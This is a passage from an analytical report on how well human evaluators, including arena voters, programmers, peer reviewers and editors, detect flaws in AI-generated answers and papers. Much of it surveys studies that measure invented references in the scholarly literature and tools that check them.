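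*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested this with newer models, using 137,293 votes in French on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Responses that used bold text, were longer or had more varied vocabulary tended to win more often. On the live site in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Expecting GPT-5.3 to be the better model would make the adjusted ranking more believable, but that expectation is not independent evidence that the ranking is right.

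Removing the influence of style did not bring the ranking closer to scores on tests with known answers, as it should have if style were only a source of bias. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, for the 38 models that appeared in both. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both put the models in the same order, was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after controlling for formatting, and 0.635 after also controlling for length and language. The drop from controlling for formatting alone was well within the margin of error, and the index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508. Still, the result does not support the idea that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to capability.

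The arena data cannot show whether raters prefer a style itself or the better answers that often come with it. Zilinskas and colleagues note that separating the two would require an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Steyvers and colleagues ran an experiment close to this, in which participants were more confident in the same answers when the explanations were longer. So length probably has some influence of its own on how plausible an answer seems, though these participants rated single answers and did not choose between two.

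### Votes and benchmark scores

The unadjusted correlation of 0.717 is also evidence in the voters' favor, because it shows that models that do well on tests with known answers tend to do well in the French arena. Caoui found a similar link on LMArena, using votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. He estimated how much features of an answer, and of the model that wrote it, contributed to the answer's appeal. A ten-point advantage on a 100-point index of benchmark scores added about as much to a model's chances as one unit of length did in Search Arena. Models that scored better on knowledge tests had an advantage on every kind of prompt, including casual conversation.

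Caoui also found that raters strongly prefer longer answers, but the size of that preference depended heavily on the assumptions. In the simplest version of the analysis, one standard deviation of extra length had a coefficient of 0.09. This rose to 0.69 when Caoui allowed preferences to differ between people and between prompts, while the coefficient for ten benchmark points stayed between 0.31 and 0.36. The link between votes and capability is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how many benchmark points a longer answer is worth. Caoui adds that length is probably partly a proxy for completeness and accuracy.

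Caoui's results on tone are more troubling. Compared with neutral answers, tentative ones had a coefficient of −0.22 and assertive ones −0.05. Voters clearly disliked hedging, but they did not reward assertiveness either. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, hedging helped people spot wrong answers when it matched the model's real uncertainty. Voters who mark down hedged answers are therefore penalising a useful warning, and a developer who trains on their votes may get a model that gives fewer such warnings. The voters' dislike may be reasonable, though, because Caoui's "tentative" category includes answers that say "I don't know", which are less useful than correct ones.

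A link between votes and benchmark scores is better evidence of how voters rank models than of how well they judge individual answers. Voters could favor a stronger model because it is right more often, or because it also writes more clearly and follows instructions better. Even if they usually favor the more accurate of two models, they may still choose its answer when it makes a convincing mistake.

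### When the preferred answer is wrong

Researchers can measure how often voters choose a wrong answer over a right one only if they know which answers are correct. Surge AI gives two examples from LMArena. In one, the winning answer misplaced a line that Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*, and the losing answer placed it correctly. In the other, the winner claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area, 117 square inches compared with about 64.

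A critic chose these anecdotes, so they show only that such votes occur. Surge AI also reports disagreeing with 52% of 500 votes it examined. Experts and voters disagreed much less often in Search Arena, 32% of the time, but in either case, disagreement doesn't prove that the voter was wrong.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favorable figure. Annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations about the same questions and rated 39 pairs as equally good. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%. An AI judge assigned the scores, so the study measures how often annotators agreed with that judge, not with a known answer.

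An older study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), did check the answers by hand. It put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. That version ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old.

The researchers then showed 12 programmers pairs of answers to up to eight of the questions, one from ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow. The programmers failed to recognise wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time. Even so, they preferred the better source overall, choosing the human answers in 65% of cases and rating them as more correct on average, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2. Ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their choices.

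In the same study, 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong, a figure critics sometimes quote. Kabir and colleagues had included five questions that ChatGPT got wrong and only three that it got right, so someone choosing among its answers at random would have picked a wrong one about 62% of the time. The 77% also rests on only about 20 choices, too few to show that errors made the answers more attractive.

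Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between how well participants knew a topic and whether they overlooked errors in it. With 12 participants, the researchers could have detected only a strong relation.

Specialists can miss errors they have the skill to find. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes domain experts who overlooked invented citations in answers about scholarly papers. The researchers suspect that the experts didn't know chatbots commonly make this kind of error, and that they had too little time to check bibliographic details.

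Participants in Kabir and colleagues' study were also short of time. They could search the web and run the code, and all of them tested at least part of one answer. But they had 20 minutes in total and got through about five questions on average, which left roughly two minutes to check and rate each answer. Arena voters can take as long as they like, but nobody pays them to check anything. When Kabir and colleagues asked what would have helped, participants suggested links to the official documentation and a way to run the code next to the answer.

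## What peer reviewers catch and what they miss

The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study had about two minutes to check and rate each answer, while peer reviewers, the specialists who assess papers for journals and conferences, usually have days or weeks. Reviewers also tend to know the subject, and an editor can ask several of them to assess the same paper. They should therefore be better placed than most evaluators to notice when a well-written paper is wrong.

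However, a reviewer may be judging three different things. *Merit* is whether the work is new and important enough to publish. *Soundness* is whether the methods and reasoning support the conclusions. *Factual accuracy* is whether individual statements are true, such as whether a table gives the numbers the researchers obtained or whether the papers in the reference list exist. A paper can be dull but sound, or exciting but dependent on a broken proof. Correctness covers soundness and factual accuracy, but not merit.

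A journal combines all three in one decision. An editor who rejects a boring paper may never notice that its statistics are also wrong. A high rejection rate for AI-written papers is therefore not evidence that reviewers find the errors in them.

### Planted errors

The BMJ, a British medical journal, tested its reviewers in the 1990s. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Smith (1997) reports in *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

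Some of these reviewers saw the authors' names and others did not. Both groups found about the same number of weaknesses, but reviewers who did not see the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection. That difference had borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that verdicts can change even when the number of weaknesses reviewers find does not.

In a trial with about 600 BMJ reviewers, Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers on randomised trials (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). The same team reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

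Most reviewers still reached the right verdict. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found only 2.13 major errors on average, yet 76% of them recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered appropriate for papers this poor. Reviewers who had attended a one-day workshop or worked through a self-teaching package found about three errors, and 84% of the workshop group and 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the trained reviewers no longer found significantly more errors than the untrained ones, but the self-taught group still recommended rejection more often (91% versus 74%). The package's more lasting effect may have been to make reviewers stricter. We can't tell from this trial, because it included no sound papers. Calculating d′ requires the rate at which reviewers reject good papers as well as the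 rate at which they reject flawed ones.

Counts of reported errors may also understate what reviewers noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who reviewed the paper with eight errors, recalls in a letter to Times Higher Education that she listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more, but they never asked. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

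This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a major flaw in how participants are assigned to groups that can distort a trial's result. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

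Missing most of the errors and still rejecting most of the papers is less odd than it sounds. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting any given error, and that spotting one makes no difference to the chance of spotting another. The chance of finding at least one of nine is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^9 = 96%

If a paper contains a single error, one reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it, and three such reviewers working separately have a 66% chance of catching it between them. These figures are only a guide, because real errors vary in difficulty and real reviewers vary in skill. The same calculation predicts that 10% of reviewers would find nothing in Godlee and colleagues' paper, and in fact 16% did.

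The planted-error papers were therefore easy to judge in one respect, because they had so many errors. The failed First Proof attempt that followed a sensible route but cited one false "standard" result is much harder to judge. Reviewers' ability to reject a paper full of mistakes is a poor guide to how often they would catch a single decisive one.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees to see how often they agree. In 2014 the committees made different accept-or-reject decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment, from 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same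 rate would have disagreed on 35%.

In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other had accepted. The committees were well short of consistent, but they agreed more often than chance would predict. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, calculate in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that a committee accepting 25% of papers at random would have accepted only a quarter of the papers that the other committee accepted.

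Most of this disagreement seems to concern merit. In 2021 the organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. Of the 203 disputed papers, they rejected four on this ground, and the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two others. The organisers later showed some of the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, what the other committee had written. In 48% of their responses, the area chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

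Some of the splits did arise because one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not say how many, and an error that both committees missed would not show up in the comparison. The review form also allowed for reviewers who had not checked the details. They could choose "fairly confident," an option whose description included the sentence "Math/other details were not carefully checked."

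The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special presentation and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. One committee's decision to accept or reject an AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence of the paper's merit, and even weaker evidence of whether it is correct.

### Complex prose in AI-assisted papers

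All of these experiments predate ChatGPT. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined what happened to one cue, complex writing, when scientists began to use AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online, often before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from the repositories arXiv (strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

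The researchers inferred AI use from the words in each abstract. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the two versions. If a later abstract's vocabulary looked more like the rewritten versions, they counted the paper as AI-assisted. This method can't detect AI help with the research itself, and it probably misses authors who heavily edited the model's text.

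To measure complexity, they used the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula in which long sentences and long words lower the result:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign, so a higher number meant more complex text. They measured the quality of preprints posted since the start of 2023 by whether each had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

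Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. This reversal appeared in all three repositories and held when the researchers accounted for the paper's field and month of posting. They found the same pattern with promotional language.

A good preprint may be unpublished only because a journal is slow, and papers from 2024 had only a few months to be published. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores as the measure of quality. More complex prose was again associated with higher scores for papers without signs of AI use and lower scores for AI-assisted ones.

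Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", and they warn that superficially convincing papers could flood the literature. But both of their measures of quality are reviewers' own verdicts, so if complex prose had hidden a paper's weakness from its reviewers, the analysis would have counted it as a good paper. Reviewers gave worse verdicts to the AI-assisted papers with the most elaborate prose, which suggests that, on average, the prose did not fool them. To show that it did, the researchers would have needed a measure that did not depend on first impressions, such as a later check of the proofs or an attempt to repeat the experiments.

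The result doesn't prove that reviewers were judging the science rather than the prose, either. An author who has a model write the whole abstract will probably end up with more complex text than one who only asks it to fix the grammar, so complexity in AI-assisted papers may largely reflect how much the model wrote. Perhaps authors who delegate the most also do weaker research, and reviewers noticed the weakness. Or perhaps reviewers recognised and disliked the chatbot style, in which case they would have marked down good papers written the same way.

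The study makes a stronger case that complex prose has become a poor shortcut for judging a paper's quality. An editor skimming submissions does not know which authors used AI, and so cannot tell whether elaborate writing should count for or against a paper.

### Submissions to one journal

Preprint data leave out most of what happens inside a journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the records of Organization Science, a management journal they help to edit, to analyse 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023, and papers with AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the increase.

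Pangram, a commercial detector, scored each abstract from 0% to 100% for how much of the writing seemed to come from AI. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. "Rejected without review" means an editor turned the paper down before any outside reviewer saw it, which journals call a desk rejection.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Rejected at either stage | Invited to revise |
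|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 84.6% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 79.4% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 87.7% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Overall rejection rates for the least and most AI-written papers differ by less than three percentage points, because this journal rejects nearly everything and because about 10% of the most AI-written papers had apparently not yet had a decision. The share of authors invited to revise their papers is more revealing, as it was almost four times as high for the least AI-written papers as for the most AI-written ones.

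Editors did most of the filtering. Among papers that went to reviewers and had a recorded outcome, the journal invited revisions for about 23% of those in the lowest AI band and 15% of those in the highest. But the few heavily AI-written papers that reached reviewers had already passed an editor's screening, so the smaller gap at this stage doesn't show that reviewers were easier to fool than editors.

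Gartenberg and colleagues believe the editors were responding to weak research and probably did not realise AI had written the text. Readability alone did not explain the rejections. At equal readability, a paper with the maximum AI score was about 27 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than one with a score of zero. The gap fell to about 19 points when the analysis also controlled for whether the team was based entirely in countries where English is not the native language.

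It disappeared when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author. Authors who rely heavily on AI may submit weaker papers, whether or not AI writes a particular one. Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that editors might also have held an author's identity or reputation against a paper. Either way, the data show no sign that AI prose helped weak papers get past the editors.

These authors treat hard-to-read prose as bad writing, the opposite of how Kusumegi and colleagues interpret the Flesch score. At Organization Science, more readable abstracts were associated with slightly fewer desk rejections, but in the preprints without signs of AI, harder prose was associated with success. The difference may come from the fields or the kinds of decision involved. The Flesch score is also a crude measure of polish, since it depends only on the length of words and sentences, not on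 whether the argument is clear.

The detector also adds some uncertainty. Gartenberg and colleagues checked the full text of 230 manuscripts and found that AI use in the abstract was a good guide to the rest of the paper on average, but unreliable for individual papers. Some papers whose abstracts looked human had plenty of AI writing further on. The editorial can show that editors thought little of the papers they rejected, but not that they found what was wrong, because nobody searched those papers for mistakes.

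The screening also took more people. The journal increased its deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to eleven, and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. Authors can also submit rejected papers to other journals. Gartenberg and colleagues found that 1.9% of the rejected papers with the highest AI scores had since appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with the lowest. That 1.9% is only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal, and many other rejected papers may still be under review elsewhere.

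### An AI-written paper that passed review

In 2025 a paper produced entirely by an AI system passed peer review. The company Sakana AI and academic researchers developed the system, called The AI Scientist, which searches the literature, proposes an idea, runs experiments on machine-learning models and writes up the results. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organisers' permission. Reviewers accepted one, and the team withdrew all three after the review.

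The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, the probability that at least one of the three papers would be accepted was 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and the most likely result was two acceptances. One acceptance is therefore no evidence that the papers were unusually persuasive. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could do as well.

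The faults in the system's papers included invented references, duplicated figures and a lack of rigour. Jeff Clune, one of its developers, also said that the logic and writing did not fit together well across a whole paper. A reader can notice a duplicated figure without special knowledge. If the accepted paper had faults of this kind, its reviewers either did not look closely or did not think such faults disqualified a workshop paper. We cannot tell which from the acceptance alone.

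The company Intology says that its system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2025 meeting, a much higher bar. But people checked Zochi's results before submission and handled the correspondence with reviewers, so they may have removed errors that reviewers would otherwise have had to catch.

Cost may matter more than persuasiveness. The AI Scientist produced a passable paper in about 15 hours for roughly $140. If one in three such papers passed review, someone could spend $1,400 on ten and expect about three acceptances, without making any single paper more persuasive.

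### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The most direct evidence that AI work can impress experts more than it should comes from research proposals. In an earlier study, reviewers scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and others by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 of these ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI system. Each researcher received one idea at random from within topics they had chosen, spent an average of about 100 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

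The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure. Afterwards they scored lower, though with only 43 ideas the final differences were not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly further than the human ideas' on all four measures. Reviewers had to predict effectiveness before the experiments but could judge it from results afterwards, and on that measure the AI ideas lost 1.9 points while the human ideas lost almost nothing.

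Participants could have carried out the AI ideas less well than the human ones, but Si and colleagues found little sign of this. Reviewers rated both groups of projects about equally for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. In six of the AI projects, they replaced an ambitious plan for human evaluation, such as recruiting native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring. One such plan had been a major reason its idea first scored high on excitement. When Si and colleagues left out all six projects, scores for the AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

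The reviewers' comments suggest another reason. Some had scored proposals on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote that the paper would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that they might well not. Once reviewers saw the results, they complained about small improvements, weak comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs, which they had hardly mentioned before.

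A high score for a proposal may therefore have been a conditional judgement more than a mistake. But reviewers judged human proposals under the same conditions, and the human proposals held up much better. The AI system seems to have been better at writing ideas that sounded likely to work than at finding ones that did, and reviewers could not tell the difference from the proposals alone. It's less clear whether this would hold for newer models or for research other than prompting.

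The second set of reviewers had experimental results to look at, while the first had only a description, so the second set were not necessarily better judges. Even among ideas from the same source, scores before and after the experiment were mostly weakly correlated. For the AI ideas, the proposals reviewers found most exciting tended to become the less exciting papers.

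## Invented references: a kind of error that can be counted

Si and colleagues' first reviewers overrated AI research proposals partly because nobody had run the experiments yet. Invented references are a fairer test of whether evaluators check what they can. An *invented reference*, also called a hallucinated, fabricated or ghost citation, is an entry in a paper's reference list for a work that does not exist. Anyone with a search engine can usually find out within minutes whether a cited work exists, without understanding the paper that cites it. When an invented reference gets through review, it is most likely because nobody looked it up, not because the error was too hard to catch.

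Invented references can rarely be recognized by appearance alone. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) includes an AI-generated reference to an article on single-session mental health treatment by Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Schleider works on that subject and has published with both of the others, and the volume and page numbers are plausible. But the article does not exist, and the DOI, the permanent identifier that should link to it, leads nowhere.

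Few reviewers seem to check references carefully. In a survey of 30 reviewers reported in *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample is small, but the evidence from published papers is consistent with it. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, each reviewed by three to five experts. The conference had told reviewers that year to flag such references, according to a statement quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026).

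Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to pick out odd-looking entries, then checks them by hand.

### Counting them in 2.5 million papers

The largest count comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They collected 111 million references from papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PubMed Central (PMC), a library of biomedical journal articles.

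According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the researchers set aside the 18% of references that gave no title and searched for the rest in two large databases of academic work, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1%. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles that software had misread. That left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers searched Google Scholar for these and accepted a work as real if they found it there or found at least three mentions of it elsewhere.

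Some real works still fail every search, for example because they appeared in an obscure journal. They failed before ChatGPT too, so Zhao and colleagues used the earlier failure rate as a baseline:

invented references in a month = all references that month × (unmatched rate that month − unmatched rate in November 2022)

They also adjusted for changes in which journals and conferences the references named. As a hypothetical example, if 0.3% of references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.7% do now, the excess is 0.4 percentage points, so about four in seven unmatched references are probably fake, though this method can't be used to identify which ones. As a check, students looked up 100 unmatched references from each archive by hand, and the share that did not exist was broadly in line with the estimates.

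The table gives the results for August 2025. The last two columns show how much the shares of papers with a few and with many unmatched references grew over the period.

| Archive | Invented share of references | Invented references that month | Papers with up to 10% unmatched | Papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | +3.6 points | +0.1 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | +1.5 points | +0.2 points |
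| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | +7.4 points | +2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | +1.4 points | +0.02 points |

Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, using a fitted growth curve to project the last months of the year. The final digits mean little, because the figure relies on that projection and because nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PMC, where the researchers must have scaled up their 10% sample.

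AI is very probably the main cause. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024, and arXiv subfields with more AI-written abstracts had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). These patterns don't prove AI use in any particular paper.

Most of the growth came from papers with a few unmatched references, not from a handful of papers full of them. This means spot checks are likely to miss the fake ones. The average PMC paper in the sample has about 51 references. If one reference in a list of 50 is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to look up 25 to have a 50% chance.

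### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv has no peer review, but moderators can reject a submission, and they do not normally check its references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 their rate of invented references was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Yet they estimate that 78.8% of invented references passed moderation and appeared on the site.

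A filter can discriminate and still let most errors through if it rejects very little. Suppose rejected manuscripts contain a share r of all references, and invented ones are 4.5 times as common there. The share of invented references that gets through is then

(1 − r) ÷ (1 − r + 4.5 × r)

For this to equal 78.8%, r must be about 5.6%. Moderation would then stop 21% of invented references and just under 6% of genuine ones. Treating each reference as an item that moderators accept or reject gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −1.2, which means that moderators distinguish invented references from genuine ones only modestly well and are very lenient. These figures are rough because the 4.5 ratio describes the end of the period and may not hold throughout.

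If moderators became stricter but their d′ stayed the same, they would have to reject about a fifth of the genuine references, along with the papers that contain them, to stop half of the invented ones. Looking up the references would work much better because it would raise d′.

Journals check papers more closely than preprint servers do, but they seldom remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Among biomedical journals, the most cited tenth had markedly lower rates of invented references and the least cited tenth had markedly higher rates, but there was no clear trend in between.

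The 85.3% covers only preprints that journals went on to publish, not those they rejected. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells reference checks to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Naddaf and Quill take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of these references. Both findings could be true if journals stop invented references mainly by rejecting the papers that contain them, whether or not an editor notices the references, and usually leave them in the papers they accept.

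### Why the estimates differ

Topaz and colleagues found far fewer invented references when they audited biomedical papers for a research letter published in The Lancet in May 2026. Their software verified 97.1 million references in PMC articles published between January 2023 and February 2026 and identified 4,046 fakes in 2,810 articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

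Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles when the team did its audit. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. But many of the articles were only months old, and their publishers may not have known about the problem. The figure is better evidence that these errors go unnoticed than that publishers refuse to correct them.

Zhao and colleagues' rate for PMC works out to roughly 0.14 invented references per paper in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found 0.005 per paper in the same library in the last quarter of that year, less than a twentieth of that rate. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each paper it lists. This restriction probably explains much of the gap.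 A paper that doesn't exist has no such number, so an invented reference could enter their count only if a person or a program had attached another paper's number to it. They left out about 28 million references without an identifier, which should include most of the fakes. They also did not estimate how many fakes their software missed, so their count is best read as a minimum.

Zhao and colleagues' method could err in the other direction by failing to match a reference to a real paper if a chatbot has heavily reworded the title. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac told Naddaf and Quill about a similar case, in which a dental journal cited one of his preprints under an altered title, listed Nature as the journal, and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint.

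Audits of computer science conferences disagree as well. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences through software that compared titles, and sixteen assistants spent about a month checking the 2,530 it flagged. More than half of these were real works, and another fifth were websites or other non-academic sources. Only 739 were invalid, including 136 real works with wrong details. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their own program, RefChecker, on papers from four conferences and counted a reference as probably invented if the work did not exist or its author list was substantially wrong.

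| Audit | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Eight conferences, 2020–2024 | 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid reference |
| Xu and colleagues | The same conferences, 2025 | 1.61% of papers had at least one |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5% of papers had at least two |

Russinovich and colleagues report a higher rate even though they count only papers with at least two bad references. This is probably partly because their definition includes real papers cited with the wrong authors, which a comparison of titles would not catch. Xu and colleagues' rate includes ordinary human mistakes, which Zhao and colleagues subtract. Such mistakes could make up more than half of Xu and colleagues' 2025 rate. For example, the same wrong title for a paper called AugMix appears in 16 of the papers they checked, possibly because the "cite"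 button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, supplies it.

A faulty detector can also create most of the problem it reports. In January 2026 a preprint claimed that 17% of references in 50 surveys of AI research could not be resolved. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes how the preprint's author later checked the surveys' source files and found that none of the 939 references he had flagged was invented. The real rate was 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. Nine of those 13 were in papers from which his first program had extracted no references.

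The rate of invented references is therefore uncertain, but audits that compare years agree that it is rising. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed 30 invented ones, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of the other suspicious entries were ordinary irregularities. At one 2026 conference, 2.3% of papers had at least one invented reference.

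### Automated checks

Looking up a reference is a mechanical task, so software should be able to do most of it. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about $0.04 a paper. At that price, scanning the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 would cost about $280,000, a negligible sum compared with the cost of producing them. Some conference organisers already use such tools. Naddaf and Quill report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for people to check, and that the organisers rejected papers with confirmed fakes.

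Checking references still takes people's time, because invented references are rare and even a good checker flags many real ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 tools on real references and deliberately corrupted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, caught 92% of the corrupted references but also flagged 16% of the real ones. If 20 references in 1,000 are fake, it would catch about 18 and raise 158 false alarms, so only one flag in ten would be right. At Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv, about one flag in 46 would be right.

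Access to databases alone did not fix this. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search three databases, the model caught 97% of the bad references but also flagged 48% of the good ones, because it tended to reject a reference as soon as one database lacked it. Every database has gaps, so a better rule is to flag a reference only when all of them lack it or when the details conflict.

A two-stage system did much better. A rule-based program settled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they caught 99% of the bad references and flagged 3.7% of the good ones. If 2% of references were fake, about one flag in three would be correct. Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit. The models are several releases old, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms.

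Authors could also run the check before they submit. An author who has read the cited paper could then clear up a false alarm in seconds. The check wouldn't deter someone who doesn't care whether the references are real, but Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the cases with one or two fakes were probably honest mistakes.

The databases may also become less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that they could not link to any real publication. A tool that treats any Google Scholar entry as proof will accept a fake reference that somebody has already cited.

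### Real references that do not support the claim

An invented reference does not necessarily make a paper's conclusions wrong. NeurIPS made this point about its own papers, noting that an author might have asked a chatbot only to format a reference. The damage depends on what the reference is for. A fake in a list of background reading may change nothing, but in a review article the cited studies are the evidence. Topaz and colleagues found that the rate of fakes was 57% higher in reviews than in other papers.

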